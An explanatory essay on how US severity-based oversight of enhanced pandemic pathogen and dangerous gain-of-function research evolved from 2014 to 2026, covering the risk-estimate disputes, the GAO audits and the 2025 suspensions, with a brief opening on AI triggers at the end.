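# How Enhanced Pandemic Pathogens and General-Purpose AI Differ as Subjects of Severity-Based Oversight

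## What is a severity-based trigger, and how does the one for pathogens work?

A severity-based trigger is a rule that starts a review, imposes safeguards or bans an activity when the harm it could cause is grave enough. It doesn't require a numerical estimate of how likely that harm is. The best-known example is the United States government's oversight of research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, which are germs that could cause a pandemic and that scientists have made more transmissible, more virulent (able to cause worse disease) or better able to overcome immunity. Supporters of this research think it helps the world prepare for natural outbreaks, while critics fear it could cause an outbreak.

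US policy has renamed and redefined the category twice. It covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" in 2017 and "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" in 2024. Since July 2026, it has covered a wider class called dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. "Gain of function" broadly means any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and most such changes have nothing to do with pandemics.

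Companies and governments have since adopted similar rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Under such a rule, a developer might have to add safeguards once a model could help someone make a biological weapon, even if few people are likely to try. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on AI and partly on how the pathogen rule works. That rule is less simple than its reputation suggests, because it ignores one kind of probability but relies heavily on another.

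### Why act on severity alone?

Insurers and risk analysts define risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) applied the same definition to pathogen research. By this definition, an accident with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a thousand people carries the same risk as one with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million, because the expected number of deaths is one per year in both cases.

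A rule based only on severity treats those two accidents very differently, and it ignores their probability, which a regulator would normally want to consider. One decent reason to use such a rule for pandemics is that the probability may be too uncertain to be useful. If informed people put it anywhere between one in a thousand and one in a billion, the expected death toll varies just as widely, and a regulator can justify almost any decision by picking a number from the range. Severity is often easier to judge, because a research proposal describes what the experiment is supposed to produce.

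A regulator also cannot learn the odds of a pandemic from experience, as it can with car crashes. Lipsitch and Inglesby note that nobody has ever stopped a readily transmissible influenza virus from spreading globally once it was widespread, so the first data point would itself be a pandemic. Most of the people at risk have not agreed to the risk. They include everyone who could fall ill, as the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, points out in *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

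In the best case, an escaped laboratory virus would die out with little illness and no deaths, but Klotz (2019) thinks the mere possibility of a pandemic is enough to demand the utmost care. Klotz still considers likelihood, and puts likelihood times consequences at the centre of the debate.

A rule based on severity alone would have no clear limit, because someone can always describe how an experiment on a microbe could end in catastrophe. Stopping all such work would also have drawbacks if its supporters are right that it helps scientists choose vaccine strains and spot dangerous viruses early. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that the work should be compared with what the same money would achieve in safer research. A usable rule therefore needs a likelihood condition, which sets how plausible a disaster must be before the rule takes it into account.

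### The dispute over the odds

The American rule grew out of two experiments on H5N1 avian influenza, a virus that has an estimated fatality rate of about 60% in people but does not spread easily between them. Ron Fouchier led a team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one in Wisconsin and Tokyo. Both teams altered the virus, and Fouchier's version could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. The work became public in 2011. In January 2012 the researchers and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause, but they did not end it until a year later, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

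After mishaps with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in US government laboratories, the White House paused funding in October 2014 for experiments that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis commissioned by the National Institutes of Health, quotes that phrase from the announcement.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, of the UPMC Center for Health Security, supported the pause. They thought years of qualitative argument had settled nothing, and they called for a quantitative assessment by people with no stake in the answer. To show this was possible, they gave an example for influenza that multiplies four things: the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected, the chance that the infection spreads out of control, the number of people a pandemic would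 infect, and the share of them who would die.

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the first of these from the records of US laboratories that handle "select agents", germs and toxins that the government lists as especially dangerous. Laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of containment, had reported four accidental infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about a 0.2% chance per laboratory each year. One simulation put the chance that such an infection would escape control at 10% to 20%. Simpler models put it at 5% to 60%, and they used this wider range. They estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance that a laboratory doing this work will start a pandemic in any given year.

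They estimated severity from the share of the world infected in past influenza pandemics (24% to 38%), a world population of 7 billion and a fatality rate of 1% to 60%. They put the toll at 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The lower figure looks like a mistake, since 1% of the 1.68 billion people infected (24% of 7 billion) would be about 17 million. Their final estimate of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year fits the 17 million figure.

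Separate records from laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases led to a higher estimate of the risk. They included three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one per hundred full-time years. At that rate, a single full-time worker has a 0.05% to 0.6% chance per year of starting a pandemic, and the expected death toll rises to between 10,000 and over 10 million.

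Lipsitch and Inglesby invited others to challenge these numbers and listed reasons they might be wrong. The numbers could be too high because most of the relevant work takes place in laboratories with better protection than the level 3 standard, and a virus that spreads among laboratory animals may not spread among people. They could also be too low, because some countries have weaker safety standards than the United States and the calculation counts only deaths, leaving out non-fatal illness and economic loss.

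Six weeks later, Fouchier (2015) challenged the calculation in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, keeping its structure but replacing most of the inputs. He estimated that, for his own facility and the ten people with access to it, an infection that went on to spread would happen far less often than once in 33 billion years. He called that risk negligible and pointed out that the planet is only about 5 billion years old.

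Fouchier started from the same accident records as Lipsitch and Inglesby, but his estimate for a ten-person laboratory like his own is about 40 million times lower than theirs. He reached it in seven steps, and Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) objected to every one in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

| Step in Fouchier's estimate | Lowers the risk by about | Objection from Lipsitch and Inglesby |
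|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses (the records show none) and divides by people with access | 14 times | A short record with no cases does not show a rate near zero, and many people with access spend little time in the laboratory |
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training, work in pairs | 10 times | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination of staff | 3 times | The recorded infection rate already includes many vaccinated workers |
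| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 times | The recorded rate reflects prompt treatment too |
| Vaccinated, treated staff give off less virus | 100 times | Clinical data point to 5 to 8 times |
| Quarantine of exposed staff | 100 times | No data support the figure, and someone has to notice the exposure first |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 times | The experiments' stated purpose was to learn about spread in people |

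Fouchier chose four round numbers (10, 100, 100 and 2) that together account for a factor of 200,000 in this gap. He acknowledged that nobody had exact figures for the effect of individual safety measures. He considered his numbers conservative, but Lipsitch and Inglesby thought they were optimistic.

The weakest part of Fouchier's calculation is probably the multiplication, which assumes that each safeguard works whether or not the others fail. Some failures defeat several safeguards at once. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff sent material out of high containment, believing it was harmless or free of a dangerous contaminant. Airtight cabinets in the laboratory that sent the material don't protect people in the one that receives it, who have no reason to take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine. Unnoticed infections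 have a similar effect. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, a quarantine that cut spread a hundredfold in the other nine cases would cut it only about ninefold on average.

The higher estimate also has weaknesses. Four infections are a tiny sample, and Fouchier was right that none of them involved a virus. But seeing no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.15% a year, not far below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. The uncertainty about what happens after an infection is harder to reduce, because nobody has observed an engineered flu virus escape and everyone had to rely on models or ordinary influenza.

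They also disagreed about severity. Fouchier considered the assumed infection and fatality rates unrealistic for a virus adapted to ferrets, while Lipsitch and Inglesby recalled that he had once called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". But if such a virus spread efficiently in people, even a fatality rate of 1% would mean millions of deaths. At that rate or higher, a regulator's decision depends much less on the exact severity than on whether the chance is one in ten thousand or one in several hundred billion.

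Other calculations also disagreed widely. Klotz (2015) gave an example with 14 deaths per laboratory per year; in 2019, Klotz calculated either 109 or 8,700, depending on the fatality rate. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that a much larger assessment by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific put the annual chance that an accident in US research of this type would cause a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%, a 50-fold range.

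Better accident data would help, but no single body collects them. Reporting requirements vary by agent and funding source, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some incidents are never known outside the institution where they happened. Some researchers conclude that a risk-benefit assessment cannot reliably settle whether the work is worthwhile. Others respond that many fields make such assessments with incomplete data.

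### How the definition changed from 2017 to 2026

The policy that ended the funding pause moved the argument over the odds of an accident to a later stage without settling it. Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier were mainly disputing whether a dangerous virus would infect someone and escape. The trigger depends on the earlier question of whether the experiment is likely to produce a dangerous pathogen. If it is, the proposal goes to extra review, where reviewers examine the laboratory's safety, among other things.

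The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) defined potential pandemic pathogens in January 2017, in its *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms*. To meet the definition, a pathogen had to be both likely highly transmissible, and so able to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, and likely highly virulent, and so able to cause significant illness or death. A very contagious virus that caused only a mild cold was outside the definition, and so was a lethal one that barely spread. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) put the definition into practice later that year with its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research*, known as the P3CO framework, after "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight".

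The framework classed a pathogen as "enhanced" if its transmissibility, virulence or both had been increased. It excluded viruses found in nature, however dangerous, and modifications made during surveillance or vaccine production.

Research that met the definition could still go ahead. A panel with expertise ranging from biosafety to ethics judged it against eight criteria and would recommend against funding a project that failed any of them. For example, the panel had to find the pathogen a credible source of a future human pandemic, the potential benefits had to justify the risks, and there had to be no equally effective and safer way to answer the same question. The framework required an assessment of risks and benefits, but it set no acceptable level of risk and did not require reviewers to produce calculations like the ones from 2014 and 2015.

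Seven years later, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined this framework with older rules on "dual use" research, which is legitimate work that someone could also use to cause harm. The policy had two tiers. Category 1 covered a list of named agents and toxins together with nine experimental outcomes, and mostly required oversight by the research institution and the funding agency. Category 2 succeeded the 2017 framework and required an additional review at the level of the government department.

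Category 2 set a lower threshold than the 2017 text. It dropped the word "highly" from the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential and required only moderate disease, where the 2017 text had required high virulence. Disrupting people's existing immunity now counted as an enhancement, alongside increasing transmissibility or virulence. The policy also added eradicated and extinct pathogens, such as the smallpox viruses and the 1918 influenza virus. The resulting pathogen had to be one that might pose a significant threat to public health, the functioning of health systems or national security, so the definition now included consequences for society as well as the pathogen's properties.

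The current rule dates from 20 July 2026. U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 policy and drops pandemic potential as a requirement. It covers research on any harmful biological agent, including toxins and diseases of animals and plants, provided that the work could lead to one or more of seven outcomes:

- worse harmful consequences from the agent;
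- disruption of immunity, or of a vaccine's effectiveness;
- resistance to useful preventive measures or treatments, or an ability to evade detection;
- greater stability, transmissibility or ability to disseminate;
- a change in host range or tropism (the species or tissues that the agent infects);
- greater susceptibility in a human, animal or plant population;
- the creation or re-creation of an eradicated or extinct agent.

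The 2017 framework lists almost the same outcomes, but as reasons for reviewers to take "extra care" with proposals that already involved an enhanced pandemic pathogen. The outcomes are now part of the definition of a much wider category. In 2017, work that disrupted immunity called for extra care only if it lacked a clinical or agricultural justification, a qualification that has since been dropped.

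Besides having an outcome on the list, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". This is the severity part of the 2026 rule, and it covers harms much smaller than a pandemic. A surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system would qualify. Trade losses in an important farm commodity might also qualify, as might a combination of smaller effects on agriculture, health care and recreation. The policy also counts hazards from information. It does not set a number of deaths or a sum of money at which consequences become significant.

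The 2026 document describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach" to a "risk-based approach". That description fits Category 1, which relied on a list of named agents. It fits the pandemic tier less well, since neither the 2017 definition nor Category 2 relied on such a list. The bigger change for that tier was to widen the consequences covered from a human pandemic to serious harm of almost any kind.

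The rule does not prohibit purely computational research, including work with software that designs novel biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The rule also applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent.

### The 2026 procedure, step by step

A virologist who wants a federal grant to study an animal virus must decide before applying whether the project is DGOF research, "potential DGOF research" (work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes, but with less certainty) or neither, and must attest to the answer in writing. A university official certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate. If the answer is "neither", the project avoids further DGOF review unless the funding agency disagrees, though a national board may audit up to a quarter of "neither" answers each year.

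If the project may fall under either definition, the virologist takes it to the university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. Together they do an initial analysis of the risks and benefits before the proposal goes to the agency. If the agency wants to fund potential DGOF research, the virologist and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, which may mean changing the experiments.

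These papers go to the independent third-party review body, a single board for the whole government made up of officials and experts from fields that include microbiology, medicine, law enforcement and ethics. Under the earlier policies, each department reviewed the research it funded. The new board is independent in that its members must have no conflicts of interest, but the funding agencies set it up. It has 90 days to review a case where practicable, or 30 if the case is expedited, such as during a declared health emergency. The board then makes a recommendation to the agency, which makes the final decision.

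The agency may not fund DGOF research, but it may fund potential DGOF research after the board has reviewed the project to ensure that it does not meet the full definition. This is the biggest change from the earlier rules. Under the 2017 and 2024 rules, reviewers could approve an experiment that would create an enhanced pandemic pathogen if the benefits justified the risks and the safeguards were good enough. Under the 2026 policy, the safeguards serve to keep a project from becoming DGOF research. The policy is not entirely consistent about this. Its definition of a risk mitigation plan rules out using such a plan to carry out either kind of research, but elsewhere the policy permits potential DGOF research after review.

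A footnote to the definition also notes that some of this research will contribute to medical countermeasures, and calls for weighing that benefit against the possible consequences. The ban is therefore less absolute than the word "prohibited" suggests, at least for projects whose classification is debatable.

After the grant begins, the committee checks the project at least once a year. If the work starts to look like DGOF research, the virologist must stop at once and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to recognise and report it can lose access to federal life-science funding for up to five years.

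The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the national board and gives institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. A 2025 order suspending federally funded potential DGOF research stays in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review bodies exist.

### The likelihood condition

Every version of the rule considers severity but also states how plausible the dangerous result must be. The wording of that second requirement greatly affects which research the rule covers.

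| Rule | Likelihood condition | What must be plausible | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | "reasonably anticipated" | A flu, SARS or MERS virus that is more dangerous in mammals | No new funding during the pause |
| 2017 framework | "reasonably anticipated" | Creation, transfer or use of an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | Department-level review |
| 2024 policy, Category 2 | "reasonably anticipated", with a definition | Development, use or transfer of a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, or of an extinct one | Department-level review |
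| 2026 policy, DGOF | "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" | One of the seven outcomes | No federal funding |
| 2026 policy, potential DGOF | "could potentially result" | One of the seven outcomes | Review by the national board |

The 2017 framework left "reasonably anticipated" undefined. The 2024 policy defines it to mean that people with relevant expertise would generally expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". They need not be highly confident, but the definition excludes experiments whose dangerous result they consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely". The 2026 policy defines "has the potential" in nearly the same way. Both definitions require a judgement about probability, though not a numerical estimate.

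A virologist who knows a virus family can often say whether a planned change might make one of its members more transmissible, but has much less to go on when estimating how often staff will carry a sample out of containment by mistake. The trigger uses the first judgement and leaves the accident rate to the later assessment of risks and benefits, where reviewers can weigh it without the whole system depending on an agreed number. The first judgement can still be difficult. Fouchier and his critics could not agree on how his virus would behave in people even after he had made it.

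The word "seeks" brings the DGOF definition closest to a pure severity test. A researcher who tries to produce one of the seven outcomes meets that part of the definition even if the attempt would probably fail. The definition also requires that the research "could" cause serious consequences, but not that it is likely to.

For everyone else, the likelihood of harm now determines whether a project is banned or reviewed. The definitions of DGOF research and potential DGOF research share the same seven outcomes and the same standard of societal harm. A project that poses a "substantial risk" of one of those outcomes cannot receive federal funding, but the board may recommend funding for a project that only "could potentially" lead to one. The policy defines neither "substantial" nor how far apart the two phrases are. Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that its vague wording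 will complicate the rules, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Lipsitch, now at Stanford, has long wanted stricter oversight. He expects that the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict, depending on how officials apply it, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

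## How well has the pathogen trigger worked?

Past oversight gives some support to Lipsitch's expectation that the 2026 policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Between 2017 and 2024, the HHS review panel saw only four projects, and auditors could not be sure it was seeing every project it should. In 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the part of HHS that funds most of its biomedical research, suspended more than 40 projects within about two months, roughly half of them on tuberculosis.

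Some of the faults in this record come from how the rules are worded, and even careful, well-staffed officials would run into them. Others are administrative, and officials could fix them without changing any definitions. Anyone who copies the rule into another field will also copy the wording faults, but not necessarily the administrative ones.

The lack of a known laboratory pandemic is poor evidence of whether the trigger has worked. For *High Risk Research* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed literature on this research and interviewed eight experts. It found no source that identified an outbreak, or even a single illness, as definitely coming from such work. Seven of the experts did not identify one either, while the eighth thought the research had caused COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt".

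Even if the seven are right, the rule may not be the reason this work didn't start a pandemic. At the top of the range that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated in 2014, ten laboratories doing this work for seven years would have about a 7% chance of starting one. Seven years without such a pandemic would therefore be likely under a good rule or a bad one. The rule can instead be judged by whether officials sent the right projects to review and could explain their decisions.

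### Four projects in seven years

The official count comes from *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, by the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that coordinates the reviews.

Two of the four projects dealt with avian influenza. NIH first funded them in 2013, and the 2014 pause interrupted them. The panel reviewed them in 2018 and found them acceptable, with changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. It also concluded that no safer method could answer the same questions equally well. NIH released the money in 2019.

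According to ASPR, the panel found the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two projects unacceptable as proposed. NIH funded the rest of the project referred in 2019 but no part of the one referred in 2024. At least on this account, the panel was clearly willing to turn work down.

GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) gives a different account of the 2019 project: the panel found the proposal acceptable with extra safeguards, and NIH then chose to fund a revised project that used other methods. In both accounts, NIH did not fund the enhanced-pathogen work. But the accounts differ on whether the panel or NIH was stricter, even though there are only four cases.

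Four looks tiny next to two other counts. NIH had identified 21 projects or awards containing experiments that fell under the 2014 pause. Officials told GAO that the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the dangerous agents and toxins covered by the separate rules on dual-use research.

However, neither comparison is quite fair. The 2017 framework required a virus to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, but the pause did not. The dual-use list includes toxins, which don't spread from person to person, and much of the research on listed agents involves no enhancement.

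A low count could also mean that the rule was deterring risky experiments. At NIH's infectious-disease institute, NIAID, a committee decided which outside proposals needed departmental review. It then let the researchers go through the review, modify or remove the work in question, or submit a new proposal. If a scientist removed a risky experiment at that point, the rule had arguably worked, but the experiment never appeared in the count.

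The more worrying explanation is that staff did not refer work that belonged in review. One grant that GAO examined shows how hard it is to tell whether this happened. The research organisation EcoHealth Alliance was studying bat coronaviruses. NIH officials said the grant fell outside the framework because nobody had shown that these viruses infected humans, and because they did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more virulent or transmissible in people.

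After the researchers reported that they had built hybrid viruses, NIH flagged a risk and added a condition to the grant that work on the hybrids must stop if their growth increased by a certain amount. NIH evidently thought faster growth was plausible enough to plan for, but it also held that nobody could reasonably anticipate a more dangerous human virus. Those positions are compatible, because a virus that grows faster does not necessarily cause worse disease in people. But a different official could have looked at the same facts and sent the grant to the panel.

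### An undefined phrase and an unnamed panel

Much of this uncertainty comes from the phrase "reasonably anticipated". GAO found that HHS had no documented standard for when research met that condition, and the panel could review only what a funding agency sent it. The framework cited examples in a 2016 report by a federal advisory board, but GAO found that these mostly repeated the definition.

One expert told the auditors that some people could read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". Under either reading, an experiment with a 30% chance of producing an enhanced pathogen would escape review, though few people would call that chance remote.

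Officials disagreed about whether this was a problem. Those at HHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) acknowledged that the definition left room for subjective interpretation and said more clarity would help. NIH officials considered the criteria well defined. Yet NIAID, which had referred every project reviewed up to September 2022, had written its own guidance on applying them. GAO took this guidance as a sign that the official text was not clear enough, which seems right. The guidance did advise staff to err on the side of inclusion, which makes widespread under-referral somewhat less likely.

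This problem comes from the wording, although HHS could have fixed much of it with a page of examples. The secrecy around the panel was an administrative failing. HHS did not publish the reviewers' qualifications or publicly explain how they applied the eight criteria, so GAO could not assess whether the panel had the technical expertise it needed.

HHS withheld details about the review panel because staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research, and because officials wanted to protect researchers' intellectual property and allow candid criticism of proposals. These are decent reasons for withholding names, but weaker ones for withholding the selection criteria, which NIH publishes for its ordinary grant reviewers, or a general description of how the panel reached its decisions.

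Three years later, in 2026, GAO looked more broadly at how HHS agencies review pathogen research. It found that the agencies' procedures generally followed US biosafety guidance. The agencies identified the risks of the pathogen and the experiment, checked the proposed safeguards, and could refuse funding if the safeguards fell short. But they did not regularly publish the outcomes of those reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk, or the number of higher-risk projects they supported.

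HHS agencies already had much of this information. In December 2024, for example, they sent a White House adviser a report on the risks they had identified in dual-use projects and the measures to reduce them. FDA officials said they did not publish such information because nobody required them to. Officials at ASPR and CDC supported publishing some general figures, such as how many proposals the agencies had rejected because of risk.

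HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation to publish more, but promised transparency once a new policy was in place. It had responded the same way in 2023, when GAO asked for a standard for "reasonably anticipated" and more openness about the panel. As of December 2025, HHS had carried out neither of the 2023 recommendations. This was unusual, since HHS and other departments had implemented 49 of GAO's 58 recommendations on the safety and security of pathogen research over the previous decade.

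A list of named pathogens would avoid most arguments about wording, but the United States' list has gaps. Laboratories that hold a pathogen on the list, called a "select agent," must register with the government and accept inspections. CDC did not add the virus that causes COVID-19 during the pandemic, because the reporting and registration rules would have slowed testing and the development of treatments. The law let officials waive those rules for only 60 days.

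In November 2021, CDC listed certain hybrids of the COVID-19 virus and the original SARS virus, after an official at one institution voluntarily told the programme about planned research. A year later, researchers at Boston University posted results from a hybrid of two strains of the COVID-19 virus. GAO notes that the listing did not cover this hybrid, because the work used no material from the original SARS virus. A list is easy to apply, but it covers only the dangers someone has thought of in advance.

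### The suspensions of 2025

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research. Two days later, NIH stopped accepting new applications for DGOF research. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 18 June, set out what would happen to existing projects. The agency would end support for DGOF projects run by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend all others until a new policy was in place. It would accept no requests for exceptions. Researchers and their institutions had 12 days to search their NIH-funded work for DGOF projects the agency had missed.

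The order's definition used the outcomes that later appeared, with some changes, in the 2026 policy. It covered research that would "seek or achieve" at least one of them and that "could result in significant societal consequences". It did not require the pathogen to have pandemic potential.

NIH then suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of which concerned tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C. The group's account draws partly on reports in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Washington Post*. In a letter to the White House, NIH deputy director Matthew Memoli flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. The group did not know how many of those concerned tuberculosis.

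NIH had placed 12 of the 22 tuberculosis awards under the outcome that covers resistance to treatment and the ability to evade detection. According to Treatment Action Group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or escape the immune system. Some were meant to weaken it. The group argued that the bacterium had already acquired these abilities in nature, and that the projects had passed peer review and complied with existing biosafety rules. It noted that tuberculosis kills about 1.3 million people a year, so delaying drug and vaccine research also carries a risk.

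The point about nature seems the most important. A severity-based trigger makes sense when an experiment might create a large new danger, but reproducing a form of resistance that is already common in patients adds little. The order's list of outcomes did not distinguish between these cases, and a study that makes bacteria resistant to a useful drug fits the wording of the resistance clause, whatever its purpose. The other half of the definition should have filtered out the harmless cases, but almost any experiment on a serious disease "could" have grave consequences if nobody has to say how likely they are.

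So the wording explains part of what happened, and who applied it explains the rest. The *Washington Post* reported, according to Treatment Action Group, that Memoli overrode NIH's experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they had considered safe. If that is right, specialists and leadership at one agency read the same definition and reached opposite conclusions about the same projects. It may also mean that staff had listed the other ten or so tuberculosis awards themselves, in which case the definition was catching this kind of work even when experts applied it.

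NIH said the suspensions carried out the executive order and White House guidance. Its director later argued more broadly in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that such research can significantly endanger American lives, and said he had promised the public strong and transparent oversight.

There is also a reasonable argument for not leaving the decision to programme staff, because the people who understand a field best often fund it and may be reluctant to stop work they have supported. White House guidance from 2017 suggested giving the review to offices that do not report to the head of the unit proposing the funding. But Memoli was a senior official at NIH, which had funded the work, so overruling the experts moved the decision higher up in the agency without making it independent. Treatment Action Group thought that suspending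 the projects after they had passed review raised doubts about the scientific integrity of the process.

The 40 suspensions outnumber the four reviews partly because the 2025 order covered a much broader class of research than the 2017 framework, which would probably not have covered most of the tuberculosis studies. The counts also measure different actions, since the framework led to a review, while the 2025 order stopped work pending review.

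### How biosafety officers saw the 2024 policy

The policy that came between these two episodes was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, the day after the executive order, and has almost no track record. The best evidence about it comes from *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025), which reports on a two-day workshop held in Reno, Nevada, in October 2024. The 45 participants were biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers from universities, medical research institutes and federal laboratories, and many of them would have had to apply the policy.

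Participants supported the policy's goals but found the text long, repetitive and hard to interpret. One said that the people responsible for the policy "literally don't know how to apply this". Another feared that two institutions would apply the same rules differently. Participants also complained that federal agencies had not explained what a risk mitigation plan should contain, what inspections would involve or how to train staff, and that nobody was paying for the extra work. Some worried that risky projects would move to places with less oversight, because the policy applied only to federally funded research.

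Gillum and colleagues invited participants through professional networks, so the group may not represent the whole profession. The workshop also took place seven months before the policy was due to start, when some confusion was natural. Later guidance might have answered the administrative questions about inspections and training.

The complaints about language are harder to dismiss. The 2024 policy defined "reasonably anticipated", as GAO had asked, and its definition would cover the experiment with a 30% chance of success. But practitioners still wanted more precise terms and practical examples. A biosafety officer can tell that 30% is a "non-trivial likelihood", but the phrase gives little help with 3%. Two or three worked examples on either side of the threshold would probably have been more useful than another sentence of definition.

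### The response to the 2026 policy

The 2026 policy addresses several of the older complaints. The U.S. Government text requires the new national board to name its members and report publicly each year on its recommendations. The board can also audit projects that researchers have declared to be outside the rules. This power is especially useful because random audits can give an estimate of how many projects the system misses, which the count of four could not do for the 2017 system.

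Scientists responded mainly to the ban's breadth. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines several categories of research broadly and that shutting them down would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, published by CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, saw the policy as a step towards holding other countries to American standards, but wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training at home. A harsher critic, quoted by SEJ, thought the policy was meant to discourage all research connected with infectious diseases.

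Hospital infection specialists were divided in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). Shahbaz Salehi, who runs infection prevention at a California hospital, supported strict safeguards but thought that ending the funding completely would undermine preparation for outbreaks. Vangie Dennis, a consultant, praised the policy's emphasis on careful oversight and transparency. Brenna Doran, another consultant, asked which specific gap a new committee would fill. The earlier audits partly answer her question, since the old panel depended on referrals that nobody outside the funding agencies checked, but they do not show that the country needed a ban.

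How much is lost under a ban depends on how valuable the research is, and experts disagree about that too. Seven of the eight people interviewed for GAO's 2026 review said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the interviewees split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One sceptic argued that developers respond to diseases found in nature, and that nobody can know whether a dangerous mutation made in a laboratory will ever arise naturally.

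The U.S. Government says on its web page about the policy that it does not intend to impede basic or applied research, but university lawyers have to work from the policy's text. In a notice to its researchers, UCLA (2026) read the policy as applying to all biological agents used in life-sciences research. The formal definition covers only agents that can cause harm, but harm to any living organism counts, so UCLA's reading may not differ much from it in practice.

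Some of the drafting is careless. The U.S. Government text defines "has the potential" to exclude outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely, but its definition of potential DGOF research uses an undefined phrase, "could potentially result". A remote possibility might therefore trigger review, unless the exclusion applies to both phrases.

The policy is also inconsistent about which institutions need a review committee. One passage requires a committee only at institutions that propose or support research with the potential for DGOF, but another requires one at every institution that receives any federal life-science funding. A small college that studies plant growth may not know whether it must find five qualified reviewers. Agency guidance could resolve both problems, but until it does, cautious institutions have good reason to assume the broadest reading.

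### Has the government met its deadlines?

The policy set three main deadlines, counted from 20 July 2026.

| Time allowed | Date | What was due |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 18 October 2026 | The national review board |
| 120 days | 17 November 2026 | Agency guidance for institutions, and a list of foreign entities of concern |
| 180 days | 16 January 2027 | Institutions' review committees and contact officials, and new terms in grants and contracts |

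As of early December 2026, the October and November dates have passed, and it is unclear whether the agencies met them. The January deadline is still ahead. The policy leaves some doubt about when the guidance was due, because its opening section gives agencies 180 days to issue it, while a later section gives funding agencies 120. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told researchers to expect the guidance within 120 days.

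The delay keeps every project that NIH identified under its 2025 notices paused until both the guidance and the board exist, including projects that the new policy might allow. Institutions must also have their own procedures in place before sending a proposal for potential DGOF research to a funding agency.

A tuberculosis project that NIH suspended in July 2025 would get its recommendation in mid-April 2027, 21 months later, if the agencies met every deadline, a university finished its preparations on 16 January 2027 and the board took its full 90 days. The board might well conclude that the project was never DGOF research.

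## What triggers do AI rules use, and what have they borrowed from biology?

A virologist applying for a grant under the 2026 policy can usually say what the planned experiment is meant to produce. The developer of a general-purpose AI model often can't, because training that improves a model's ordinary programming may also make it better at writing malware, and nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. AI rule-writers have therefore looked for other things to measure. Some rules count the computation used to train a model, and others describe tasks the finished model can do. Two American states have also specified the number of deaths and amount of damage they want to prevent.

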